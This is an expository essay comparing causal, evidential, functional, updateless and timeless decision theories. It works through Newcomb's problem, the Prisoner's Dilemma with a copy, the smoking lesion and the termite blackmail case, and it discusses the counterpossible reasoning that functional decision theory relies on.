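# Classifying decision theories that respond to predictors and copies: causal, evidential and functional

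## Predictors, copies and the two standard calculations

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. The usual answer is that she should maximise expected utility. For each act, she lists the possible outcomes and assigns each one a utility, which measures how much she wants it, and a credence between 0 and 1, which measures how confident she is that it will happen if she does the act. She multiplies each outcome's utility by its credence, adds up the products for each act, and does the act with the highest total.

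Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ over the meaning of "if" in "if the agent does this act, that outcome will follow". In EDT, it concerns how confident the agent would be of the outcome on learning that she had done the act, while in CDT it concerns what the act would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The two readings give the same answer in most choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that he should not study because he will either pass his exam or fail it, and studying is wasted effort in both cases. His mistake is to treat the result as settled. Studying helps to cause a pass and is therefore also evidence of a pass, so both theories recommend it.

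The readings differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss does not affect the second. An agent is in a similar position if someone has already forecast her choice, or if she knows that a copy of her is working through the same decision. Her act gives her evidence about the forecast or the copy's choice without causing either.

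### Four problems

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that started the argument, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick asked his readers to imagine a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including their own. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) add numbers to the story in *Functional Decision Theory*, which proposes a rival to both standard theories. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already forecast her choice, put the million in box B if and only if the forecast was one-boxing, and left. If box B is full, she gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,001,000 by two-boxing. If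 it is empty, she gets nothing by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing. Dollars stand for utility throughout, so a second million would be worth as much to her as the first.

In the transparent version of the problem, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that she will leave box A behind on seeing box B full. She sees the million in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher's 2006 work, but in the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett finds a case with visible contents as early as 1978.

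The third problem replaces the predictor with an exact copy of the agent. The two play a Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each knows that the other reasons just as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

The smoking lesion problem is a useful control because no one in it models the agent. It describes an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, also gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

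In all four stories, the agent can take a guaranteed $1,000, and something that her act does not cause determines whether she also gets $1,000,000.

### Learning that one has acted, and making it so

Drawing the problem as a causal graph helps to state the two theories exactly. In a causal graph, each node is a variable, each arrow runs from a variable to one it directly influences, and the arrows never form a loop. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard account of these graphs. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use it to compare the theories.

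The graph for Newcomb's problem needs a node for the agent's policy, which maps what she may observe to what she does. In the ordinary version she observes nothing that bears on the choice, so her policy is a disposition to take one box or two. (In the transparent version she might see box B full or empty, and she can take one box or two in each case, which makes four policies.) An arrow runs from the policy to the act, because the policy produces the act. Another runs from the policy to the prediction, because the predictor studied what sort of agent she is. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of box B, and both those contents and the act have arrows to the payoff. No arrow connects the act and the prediction, which match because the policy is their common cause.

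Barnett gives two conditions that a graph of this kind must meet. First, if two variables are correlated and neither influences the other, the graph must include a common cause that explains the correlation. Second, once a variable's direct causes are known, only variables downstream of it can give further information about it. So if the agent knew her policy for certain, her act would tell her nothing new about the prediction. In the usual version of the problem she is not certain of her policy, so her act is informative.

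Conditioning on a statement means revising one's credences as one would on learning that it is true. Suppose the agent conditions on the statement that she takes one box. She first reasons backwards along the arrow from act to policy, since her act is evidence that she is a one-boxing sort of agent. She then reasons forwards from her policy to the prediction and the box, and her credence that box B is full rises to 0.99.

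An intervention on the same node, which Pearl writes do(X = x), instead sets the variable from outside the graph. It cuts the arrows into that variable and leaves the arrows out of that variable in place. When the agent intervenes on her act, she cuts the arrow from her policy, so the act stops being evidence about what sort of agent she is. She then recomputes only what lies downstream of the act, which in Newcomb's problem is the payoff. The prediction and the contents of box B stay as they were. The intervention is hypothetical, a way of supposing that the act happens without inferring anything about what caused it.

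With D for the agent's decision, d for a particular option, U for utility and E for an expected value, the two theories are:

EDT: choose the d that maximises E[U | D = d, observations]

CDT: choose the d that maximises E[U | do(D = d), observations]

Both formulas treat observations in the same way, by ordinary conditioning. The whole difference is in the "do".

MacDermott and colleagues ask what data an agent would need to use each formula. EDT requires only a record of what similar agents saw, did and received when they faced the same problem. CDT requires a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts at random and the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. The two studies would give different results in Newcomb's problem. In the observational study, one-boxers would receive far more money than two-boxers. In the trial, the predictor would have filled the boxes according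 to the subjects' own dispositions, and random assignment would spread the full boxes evenly across the two groups, so two-boxers would receive $1,000 more on average.

The evidential formula is undefined for any act to which the agent gives zero credence. It uses credences conditional on the act, which are calculated by dividing the credence in the act and outcome together by the credence in the act. An agent who is already certain that she will two-box therefore has no evidential value for one-boxing. By convention, she drops it from her list of options, whatever it might have paid. The usual calculation assumes that she is at least slightly unsure what she will do.

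### Newcomb's problem worked through

Take the evidential agent first. Given that she takes one box, her credence that it is full is 0.99:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Given that she takes both, her credence that box B is full is only 0.01:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box by a wide margin, and would do so even if the predictor were far less accurate. On this calculation, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever it raises her credence in the million by more than 0.001 compared with two-boxing. If the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough.

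For the causal agent, let p be her credence that box B is full, whatever that happens to be. Intervening on her act leaves p alone:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000, whatever the value of p. A causal agent who knows that she usually takes both boxes will be fairly sure that the predictor foresaw this, which puts p at 0.01. She then expects $11,000 from both boxes and $10,000 from one. If she were instead convinced that the predictor took her for a one-boxer, with p at 0.99, she would expect $991,000 from both boxes and $990,000 from one, and would still take both. She is following the principle of dominance, that an agent should choose an act if it is better than the alternative in every state of the world that she cannot affect. Nozick's paper made the problem famous as a conflict between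 that principle and maximising expected utility, which philosophers at the time calculated with conditional credences.

### The other three problems

The same two calculations give these results.

| Problem | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) | Both boxes, better by $1,000 |
| Transparent version, box B seen full | Both boxes ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) | Both boxes, by the same figures |
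| Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy | Cooperate ($1,000,000 against $1,000) | Defect, better by $1,000 |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain ($990,000 against $11,000) | Smoke, better by $1,000 |

The transparent version is the one case where causal and evidential decision theory agree. Once the agent has seen the million in box B, her act gives her no further evidence about what is there, so both theories recommend taking the extra thousand as well. But a competent predictor can work this out beforehand, and so will nearly always leave box B empty for both kinds of agent. Over many rounds such agents average $11,000, so any advantage EDT has in the ordinary problem depends on the agent not seeing inside box B before she chooses. An agent who would take only box B on seeing it full, and both boxes on seeing it empty, would average $990,010.

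In the game against the copy, the evidential agent reasons that if she cooperates, her copy will too. The causal agent reasons that her choice has no effect on her copy's. She assigns a fixed probability to the copy's cooperating and finds that, whatever that probability is, defecting earns her $1,000 more than cooperating. Her copy reasons the same way, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each.

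Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are the same. He described a prisoner's position with three conditions. The prisoner may take a thousand or leave it. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it. He gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand. Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions, but in the third, the million depends on a prediction that the agent will leave the thousand. Lewis argued that this difference is inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as there is some process whose result could have been used to predict the choice. The clearest example is simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of the predicament to see what it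 does. The replica may be a living person or a computer program. The other prisoner is in the same predicament, so he is the most readily available replica.

The replica can be a poor one, since very modest accuracy is enough to make the two theories disagree. Lewis put the threshold at the same 50.05 per cent and concluded that ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas, between people who are only somewhat alike, are Newcomb problems too. He would defect even against a perfect twin, because his choice does not affect the other prisoner's. His argument that the two problems are equivalent applies whether one favours one-boxing or two-boxing. Barnett, who favours one-boxing, concludes that any theory that gives weight to predictors must also give weight to simulations and copies, and vice versa.

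The smoking lesion has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but most people's intuitions about it go the opposite way. Yudkowsky and Soares get the evidential figures by relabelling, taking everyone with the lesion to be a smoker and everyone without it to abstain. Smoking then lowers the agent's credence in escaping cancer from 0.99 to 0.01, so the evidential agent refrains. She gives up a pleasure that does her no harm to avoid bad news about a lesion she either already has or lacks. She would still refrain if the lesion were only about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among abstainers. Lewis called this kind of choice managing the news, and many philosophers count it against EDT, although Ellery Eells and others have argued that an evidential agent with enough insight into her own desires would smoke after all.

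Neither formula, therefore, recommends both taking one box and smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Allan Gibbard and William Harper the view that this combination is inconsistent. In both problems, a background process that the act does not affect has already determined the outcome worth a million, and the agent then chooses whether to take the thousand. Treating the cases differently requires finding something that distinguishes a predictor from a lesion.

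### Several versions of the causal theory

The original causal solution predates the use of Pearl's graphs in this debate. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested it in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper developed and published it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first printed in 1978). They held that an agent should ask of each act what would happen if she performed it, and they replaced the older theory's conditional credences with credences in conditionals of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen". They also distinguished an act's value as news from its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants, two quantities that had shared one name.

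Lewis preferred a version without the conditionals. The agent spreads her credence over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts, and works out the utility of each act under every hypothesis. James Joyce, whose 1999 book gave the theory its most general mathematical footing, uses imaging. To suppose an act, the agent moves her credence in each possible world where she does not do it to the nearby worlds where she does.

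These devices work quite differently, but in Newcomb's problem they all give the same result. The agent's credence that box B would be full if she took one box equals her credence that it is full, and the same holds for taking both. In Lewis's terms there are two live hypotheses, "full whatever I do" and "empty whatever I do", and two-boxing pays $1,000 more under each. Barnett, citing Joyce and Pearl, notes that the leading formalisms assign the same values once one has described the causal situation correctly, and chooses Pearl's largely on aesthetic grounds.

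The agreement has limits. If a coin is fair, it may be neither true nor false that it would land heads if the agent tossed it, and then credences in such conditionals need not add up to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions make equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions, but their recommendations can differ in other cases. Lewis thought causal theorists differed mainly in "emphasis and formulation". In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls having found this judgement too ecumenical. These differences don't affect the four problems above.

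In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga describes all these theories with a single template. Each theory takes the agent's credences, changes them by supposing that she does a certain act, and computes an average utility from the result. EDT supposes the act by conditioning on it, while the versions of CDT use counterfactuals or imaging on dependency hypotheses. In this template, EDT and CDT differ only in how they suppose the act, and there may be other ways to suppose it.

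### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers object to the causal calculation with the taunt that Lewis used as a title, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* If a hundred evidential agents and a hundred causal agents face Newcomb's predictor, about ninety-nine of the evidential agents will leave with $1,000,000, and about ninety-nine of the causal agents with $1,000. Everyone can foresee this, including the causal agents. If a theory of choice is supposed to help agents get what they want, a theory whose followers predictably end up with less money seems to be the wrong one.

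Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Box B was already empty when they chose, so neither act would have made them rich. The millionaires each gave up another thousand dollars they could have had. In Lewis's words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He adopted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well, and their wealth doesn't show how one should choose.

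As Barnett reports, Joyce puts the reply in terms of the agent's point of view. The story stipulates that the agent believes her act cannot affect what the predictor did, so she sees her options as some fixed sum N and N + $1,000, not $1,000 and $1 million. Joyce grants that an agent who expects to meet the predictor would do well to become a one-boxer while there is still time to influence the forecast. He sees no conflict between wanting to be that sort of person and holding that two-boxing is the better act once the boxes are in place.

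Lewis did not think the reply should convert anyone. He argued that one-boxers cannot accept even its abstract moral, that a good enough predictor can always enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose a predictor promises the million to whoever makes the choice that EDT condemns. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing makes the million nearly certain, so EDT recommends it. The same reasoning applies if the choice is two-boxing. If the two acts tie, EDT condemns neither, so the predictor never pays the million and two-boxing is better by a thousand, which contradicts the tie. No such predictor is therefore possible. Evidentialists can consistently deny the moral and causalists can go on asserting it, a result Lewis called a standoff.

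Yudkowsky and Soares offer another reply to the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They concede that one can always rig a problem in favour of a bad theory. For example, a predictor could pay people for following the rule of doing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor does not reward any particular way of reaching a decision. The payment depends only on which boxes the agent will take, and an agent following any theory can qualify by being predictably willing to leave $1,000 behind. A causalist can accept all of this and still point out that leaving the money gains nothing once the prediction has been made.

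Evidential agents don't always do better than causal ones. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes a case with a sequence of choices in which they predictably do worse, and remarks that for almost any two theories one can find problems that favour each. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), defends Lewis's view that the taunt does not resolve the debate over CDT. That seems right for the choice between these two theories. The taunt compares different agents facing differently filled boxes, while the reply compares two acts by one agent facing one box, and deciding which comparison matters already means deciding what to hold fixed. Philosophers also remain divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent favoured two boxes and 31 per cent favoured one.

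CDT itself, however, distinguishes predictors from lesions when an agent can commit in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares recount a test from Yudkowsky's earlier work in which a causal agent is offered two binding commitments. The first is to take a single box, and it takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast. The second is to give up smoking, and it takes effect before any cancer develops. She will readily accept the first, because it causes the predictor to fill box B, and decline the second, because it does not affect her chances of survival. The two problems therefore differ causally, but the standard formula misses the difference because it evaluates only the act, at the moment of acting.

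Several parts of that formula could be changed. One could intervene on the agent's policy, which does have an arrow to the prediction, or, as functional decision theory does, on the output of the computation that she and her copy both carry out. One could stop conditioning on what she has seen. One could also keep the formula and change her beliefs. If the predictor works by simulation, she cannot be sure that she is not the simulation, in which case her act may cause the predictor to fill the box. Or she could keep CDT unchanged and use it once, early on, to choose how to make all her later decisions. Which of these changes would make an agent take one box, cooperate with her copy and still smoke, and do they all lead to the same theory?

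## How functional and timeless decision theory calculate

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps most of the causal calculation but changes what the agent supposes. A causal agent supposes that she does a certain act and works out what would follow. A functional agent treats her act as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She supposes that this function returns a certain output and works out what would follow everywhere the function is computed. If a predictor has already run through her reasoning, or a copy is running through it now, she supposes that they get the same result.

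Yudkowsky and Soares write this as a third formula beside the causal and evidential ones. With F for the agent's decision function and x for what she has observed:

FDT: choose the d that maximises E[U | do(F(x) = d)]

In the causal formula, the agent intervenes with do(D = d) and conditions on her observations. FDT differs in two ways. The agent intervenes on F(x), a mathematical fact, instead of D, a physical one. She also uses her observations as an input to F, where they determine which variable she sets, instead of conditioning on them. For example, an agent who sees that box B is full sets F(full) rather than F(empty).

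F is also the procedure she is using to decide, so her model of the world contains a variable for the result of the calculation she is still doing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless. She can have a variable for a value she does not yet know, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy

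The functional agent's graph for Newcomb's problem starts with F's output. One arrow runs from it to her act, because her body does what the function returns, and another runs to the prediction, because the predictor has modelled the function. The rest of the graph is the same as before. It has the same shape as the graph that starts with her policy, but a policy is a state of a particular agent at a particular time, while F's output is more like the sum of 6288 and 1048, which is 7336 on every working calculator.

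She first sets F to "one box" and follows the arrows. She takes one box, and with probability 0.99 the predictor has foreseen this and filled box B, so she expects $990,000. Then she sets F to "both boxes". She takes both, box B is empty with probability 0.99, and she expects $11,000. So she chooses one box. She gets these figures by reasoning only forwards, from the function to its effects, while the evidential agent gets the same figures by reasoning backwards from her act to the sort of agent she must be.

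By this point she is almost certain that she will take one box, and so 99 per cent sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should still not take both, because for her to do so F would have to return "both boxes", and then the predictor's model of F would have returned it too. So when she imagines taking the extra thousand, she also imagines that box B is probably empty. She doesn't need to believe that anything travels back in time, since two calculators can give the same answer to a sum without exchanging signals.

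In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy, the functional agent's graph has arrows from F's output to her choice and her copy's choice, and from both choices to the payoff. If she sets F's output to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. The causal agent held fixed the probability that her copy cooperates, but for the functional agent it is 1 when F's output is set to "cooperate" and 0 when it is set to "defect". She therefore never considers the outcomes in which the two choose differently.

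### Where FDT and EDT disagree

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows what difference it makes to treat observations as inputs. The graph now has two function nodes, F(full) and F(empty). The predictor models F(full), and the prediction determines what the agent sees, and so which of the two nodes controls her act. She has seen the million, so she sets F(full). Suppose it returns "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresaw this and she gets $1,000,000. Otherwise she would have found box B empty and F(empty) would have controlled her act. If F(empty) returns "both boxes", her expected payoff is:

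0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

If F(full) returns "both boxes", she has only a 0.01 chance of finding the million, and expects $11,000. So she leaves the thousand, even though she can see the million. Causal and evidential agents, who condition on what they see, would take the thousand too. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a post based on his referee's report on the FDT paper, calls such recommendations "insane", because the agent gives up money to improve her chances of something already settled. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take both boxes hardly ever see a full one.

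In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from F to the lesion or the cancer, because neither models or computes F. Supposing that F returns "smoke" does not change the chance of cancer, so the agent smokes. F is a fixed function, so a lesion can change its inputs but not what it returns for given inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suppose that the lesion changes the agent's desires. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, without it she slightly dislikes smoking, and she cannot tell which desires she has. If p is her credence that she has the lesion, smoking comes out better by p × $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as badly confused, partly because it requires people to be ignorant of their own desires, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

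They prefer a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains in the letter that he sends it only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not.

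An evidential agent who gets the letter will pay, since paying would make her certain that the house is sound. The usual defence of EDT in the lesion case does not help here, because she would pay even if she knew her own desires perfectly. A functional agent refuses, because in her graph F's output affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites. If F returns "pay", letters come only when the house is sound, and each one costs her $1,000. If F returns "refuse", they come only when there are termites, and she pays nothing on top of the damage.

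The causal agent also refuses, but for a different reason. She reasons that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites. In that case, an infallible predictor would have been wrong.

### Subjunctive dependence

These graphs need a rule for which arrows may leave F. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. This holds for two calculators on opposite sides of the world, whether or not they share a cause in the history of arithmetic. If humans and aliens had worked out arithmetic independently, their calculators would agree just as well. The link is weaker, but still present, when a predictor is imperfect. Similarly, one calculator's answer is good evidence of what the other shows, even though a stray cosmic ray might spoil it.

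Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Their example is a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays, and who would have written something else if the display had been different. She does no arithmetic herself, so the relation they have in mind is wider than their definition, which covers systems that compute the same function. Correlation alone is not enough. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

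A predictor's accuracy alone does not give a functional agent reason to take only one box. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) imagine that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed functional agent who knows this takes both boxes, since F's output makes no difference to the prediction. Most cases are less clear, and it can be hard to settle whether two processes run the same algorithm.

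Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by analogy with CDT, replacing causal dependence with subjunctive dependence. They also describe the difference in terms of types and tokens. The causal agent changes one token, her own act here and now, while the functional agent changes the type and therefore all its tokens.

### From UDT and TDT to FDT

Most of these ideas first appeared in August 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an artificial agent's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. If S returns Y when given X, any program that calls S with X will receive Y. The choice also affects any program that calls a different routine whose outputs always match those of S. Dai treats the physical universe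 as a program of this kind. Since the agent does not know which program the universe is, it considers many candidates, looks for the places where each one calls S with X, and returns the Y with the highest expected utility across them.

The algorithm never explicitly updates its beliefs on X. It can ignore programs that never call S with X and do not otherwise depend on its output, but it does not have to set their probability to zero. This feature gave the theory its later name, updateless decision theory (UDT), which the original post does not use, as the *Timeline of decision theory* notes. In a later version the algorithm chooses its whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. Before it receives any input, the algorithm computes for every possible policy f:

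EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E ranges over the ways the candidate programs might run, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm picks the best policy and then only has to look up the output that policy assigns to each input.

Yudkowsky had been developing timeless decision theory (TDT) separately, and six days after Dai's post he published a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which argues for including mathematical facts in causal graphs. Suppose that one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are set to compute 123 × 456. You know their initial states fully but have not done the multiplication. By the usual rules for causal graphs, seeing one display should then give you no information about the other. But if you learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you know that the one on Venus does too. The two displays must therefore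 have some unknown factor in common, and the only thing you do not know is the product. So the graph needs a node for the product, with an arrow to each calculator. The output of an agent's own decision procedure is also the answer to a computation, and TDT intervenes on that output.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) develops the idea at book length. It replaces smoking with chewing gum in a hypothetical case where gum protects people. Chewing gum cuts the death rate from throat abscesses from 99 to 89 per cent among people with a certain gene, and from 11 to 8 per cent among everyone else. But people with the gene are more likely to chew gum, so chewing it is evidence of having the gene and therefore of a higher risk of death. A TDT agent chews gum, takes one box in Newcomb's problem and can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

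The formula in Yudkowsky's summary conditions on the rest of the universe before it intervenes, so a TDT agent still updates on what she has seen. This matters in problems such as counterfactual mugging, where an agent must decide whether to pay after learning that she has lost a bet.

Soares and Fallenstein identified two advances from this period: choosing whole policies, and reasoning about what would follow if a computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares built FDT around the second. Their main formula sets F's output for one observation at a time. They say in a footnote that they would rather set the whole policy, but they think this matters only in some multi-agent problems.

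Levinstein and Soares then presented FDT to philosophers in a form closer to Lewis's. They summed up the theory in the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." As in Lewis's theory, the agent divides her credence among dependency hypotheses, but here each hypothesis describes what the world would be like if her algorithm returned a given act.

| Theory | What the agent sets | What she does with observations |
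|---|---|---|
| UDT, first version (2009) | Her code's output for the input she received | Uses them as the input, without updating |
| UDT, later version | A whole policy | Looks up the policy's answer |
| TDT (2009–10) | The output of the computation she carries out | Conditions on them first |
| FDT (2017) | Her function's output for what she observed, or a whole policy | Uses them to pick which output to set |

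### Supposing the impossible

FDT seems to need a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is impossible, for every option the agent turns down. If F returns "one box" for a given input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so its returning "both boxes" is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to 7337. A causal agent who considers an act she won't perform also supposes something false, but it could have been true.

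To draw the arrows leaving F, one must already know what would be different if F returned something else. Pearl's notation makes this difficulty easy to miss, because once the graph is drawn, one can set a node to any value, even an impossible one, and recompute everything downstream. Pearl worked out how to find causal arrows by observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for the arrows that leave a mathematical fact, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In the examples above, the description of each problem supplies the graph.

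They consider avoiding counterpossibles by having the agent ask what would happen if she ran a different function, which is possible. But the predictor modelled the function she actually runs. For the prediction to match the different function, she would have to imagine every predictor of her actual function forecasting as if it gave the other function's outputs, and she would again be supposing something impossible.

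Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would hold if the twin prime conjecture, unproved at the time of the paper, were false. But those mathematicians did not know whether the conjecture was false. The functional agent in Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that F returns "one box", but must still work out what box B would contain if it did not.

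Schwarz doubts that there is any good model of this kind of supposition. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. A functional agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if F returned "both boxes", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

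His next worry is about probability. Suppose the agent gives credence 1 to the impossible claim that F returns "both boxes". She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, or she could not calculate anything. But basic arithmetic may entail that F does not return "both boxes", and the probability axioms require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties. She would then have to give credence 1 to both a claim and its negation, while the axioms require the two credences to add up to 1. This would also undermine one of the arguments for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT inherits Joyce's theorem that agents whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will maximise expected utility, but Joyce's proof assumes that credences stay coherent when the agent supposes an act.

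Schwarz also asks whether F's outputs for other problems would have stayed the same if it had returned a different output for this one. If they would have changed, FDT could recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem.

He suggests the simpler supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Such agents are possible, even if they do not follow FDT. He does not see why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent keep assuming that she follows FDT in every supposition.

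### Two readings of "my decision algorithm"

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) develops this suggestion and defends the use of counterpossibles. He is a causal decision theorist and grants FDT's verdicts only for the sake of argument. He states FDT in terms of imaging, as Joyce states CDT, but the agent supposes that her decision algorithm ranks the act highest, not that she does the act.

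The phrase "my decision algorithm" is ambiguous in the way that "the number of planets" is. There are eight planets but there might have been nine, so "the number of planets" can refer to different numbers in different possible worlds, while "eight" always refers to the same one. Similarly, "my decision algorithm" might mean whichever algorithm the agent runs in the world under consideration. On that reading, "my algorithm returns both boxes" is true in any world where she runs an algorithm that returns both boxes. There are many such worlds, so she is not supposing anything impossible.

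Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough to give FDT's main verdicts. If the agent had run an algorithm that takes both boxes, a predictor who studied her would probably have noticed, so she still takes one box. Running a different algorithm would not have removed a lesion she was born with, so she still smokes. He also thinks this reading suits most people better, since they do not know which algorithm they run.

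He does not discuss the game against a copy, which is harder. When the copy was made by duplicating her, it is natural to say that if she had run a different algorithm, the copy would have run it too. But suppose two strangers with no shared history run the same function, like the humans and aliens who each discovered arithmetic. If one of them had run a different function, the other would still have run the original. On this reading, she has no reason to cooperate with the stranger, although the stranger's choice subjunctively depends on the same function as hers. The reading removes the impossibility, but it also removes some of what distinguished FDT from a causal theory about dispositions.

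On the other reading, "my decision algorithm" names the one function the agent actually runs, and what she supposes is impossible. She must read it this way under an assumption Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. The assumption is that she is certain she would still be running that function even if it had returned something else. Few people have that certainty, although Kocurek allows that someone might gain it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans.

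The assumption is more plausible for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, the kind of agent FDT's developers had in mind from the start. If the agent knows exactly what program it is running, and keeps this fixed while it compares its options, it has to suppose that a different choice would be a different output of the same program. Knowing its code is not quite enough, though, because an agent could know which program it runs and still believe that if it had taken both boxes, it would have been running another one. Counterfactual Robustness rules out this belief, and Schwarz's question about why an agent should hold its algorithm fixed applies to artificial agents too.

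For agents who do meet the assumption, Kocurek points to existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and ask which are most similar to the actual world. Such worlds need not contain everything that follows from a contradiction, so box B does not have to be empty and full at once. Others extend causal graphs to include facts that could not have been otherwise, much as FDT does. Kocurek prefers to treat a counterpossible as a temporary change in what words mean. To suppose that F returned "both boxes", the agent reinterprets the terms so that the sentence comes out true, then checks what else is true on that interpretation.

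This also gives him an answer to Schwarz about the probability axioms. A theorist stating the axioms uses "not" in its classical sense, but an agent entertaining an impossibility may be using it in another sense. Suppose she gives credence 1 to "A and not-A". If her "not" isn't classical, the theorist can describe her credences without contradiction. The theorist still gives credence 0 to A together with its classical negation, and the axioms, stated in the theorist's terms, all hold.

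This shows that the expected-utility calculation can be well defined, but not what numbers to put into it. Many reinterpretations would make "F returns both boxes" true, including some on which the predictor's model returns "one box". The agent needs a reason to set those aside beyond the fact that FDT is supposed to recommend one-boxing. Kocurek accepts that context decides which interpretations are reasonable and that the problem remains to some extent. He suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which graphs or similarity orderings give them the most utility.

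### Whether CDT imagines the impossible too

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal agents face the same difficulty. Suppose a causal agent's function returns "both boxes", and she asks what she would have got by taking one box with the prediction unchanged. They say she is imagining that her act changes while the function's output stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They add that in a deterministic world she could only ever have done one thing, so if functional agents cannot control what a function returns, causal agents cannot control what they do either.

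Schwarz rejects this account of CDT. He says that when a causal agent considers taking one box, she considers a situation where her decision function also returns "one box". He knows of no reason why she should hold the function's output fixed. In his view, Lewis's, Joyce's and Brian Skyrms's versions of CDT certainly do not use impossible propositions, and Pearl's plausibly does not either.

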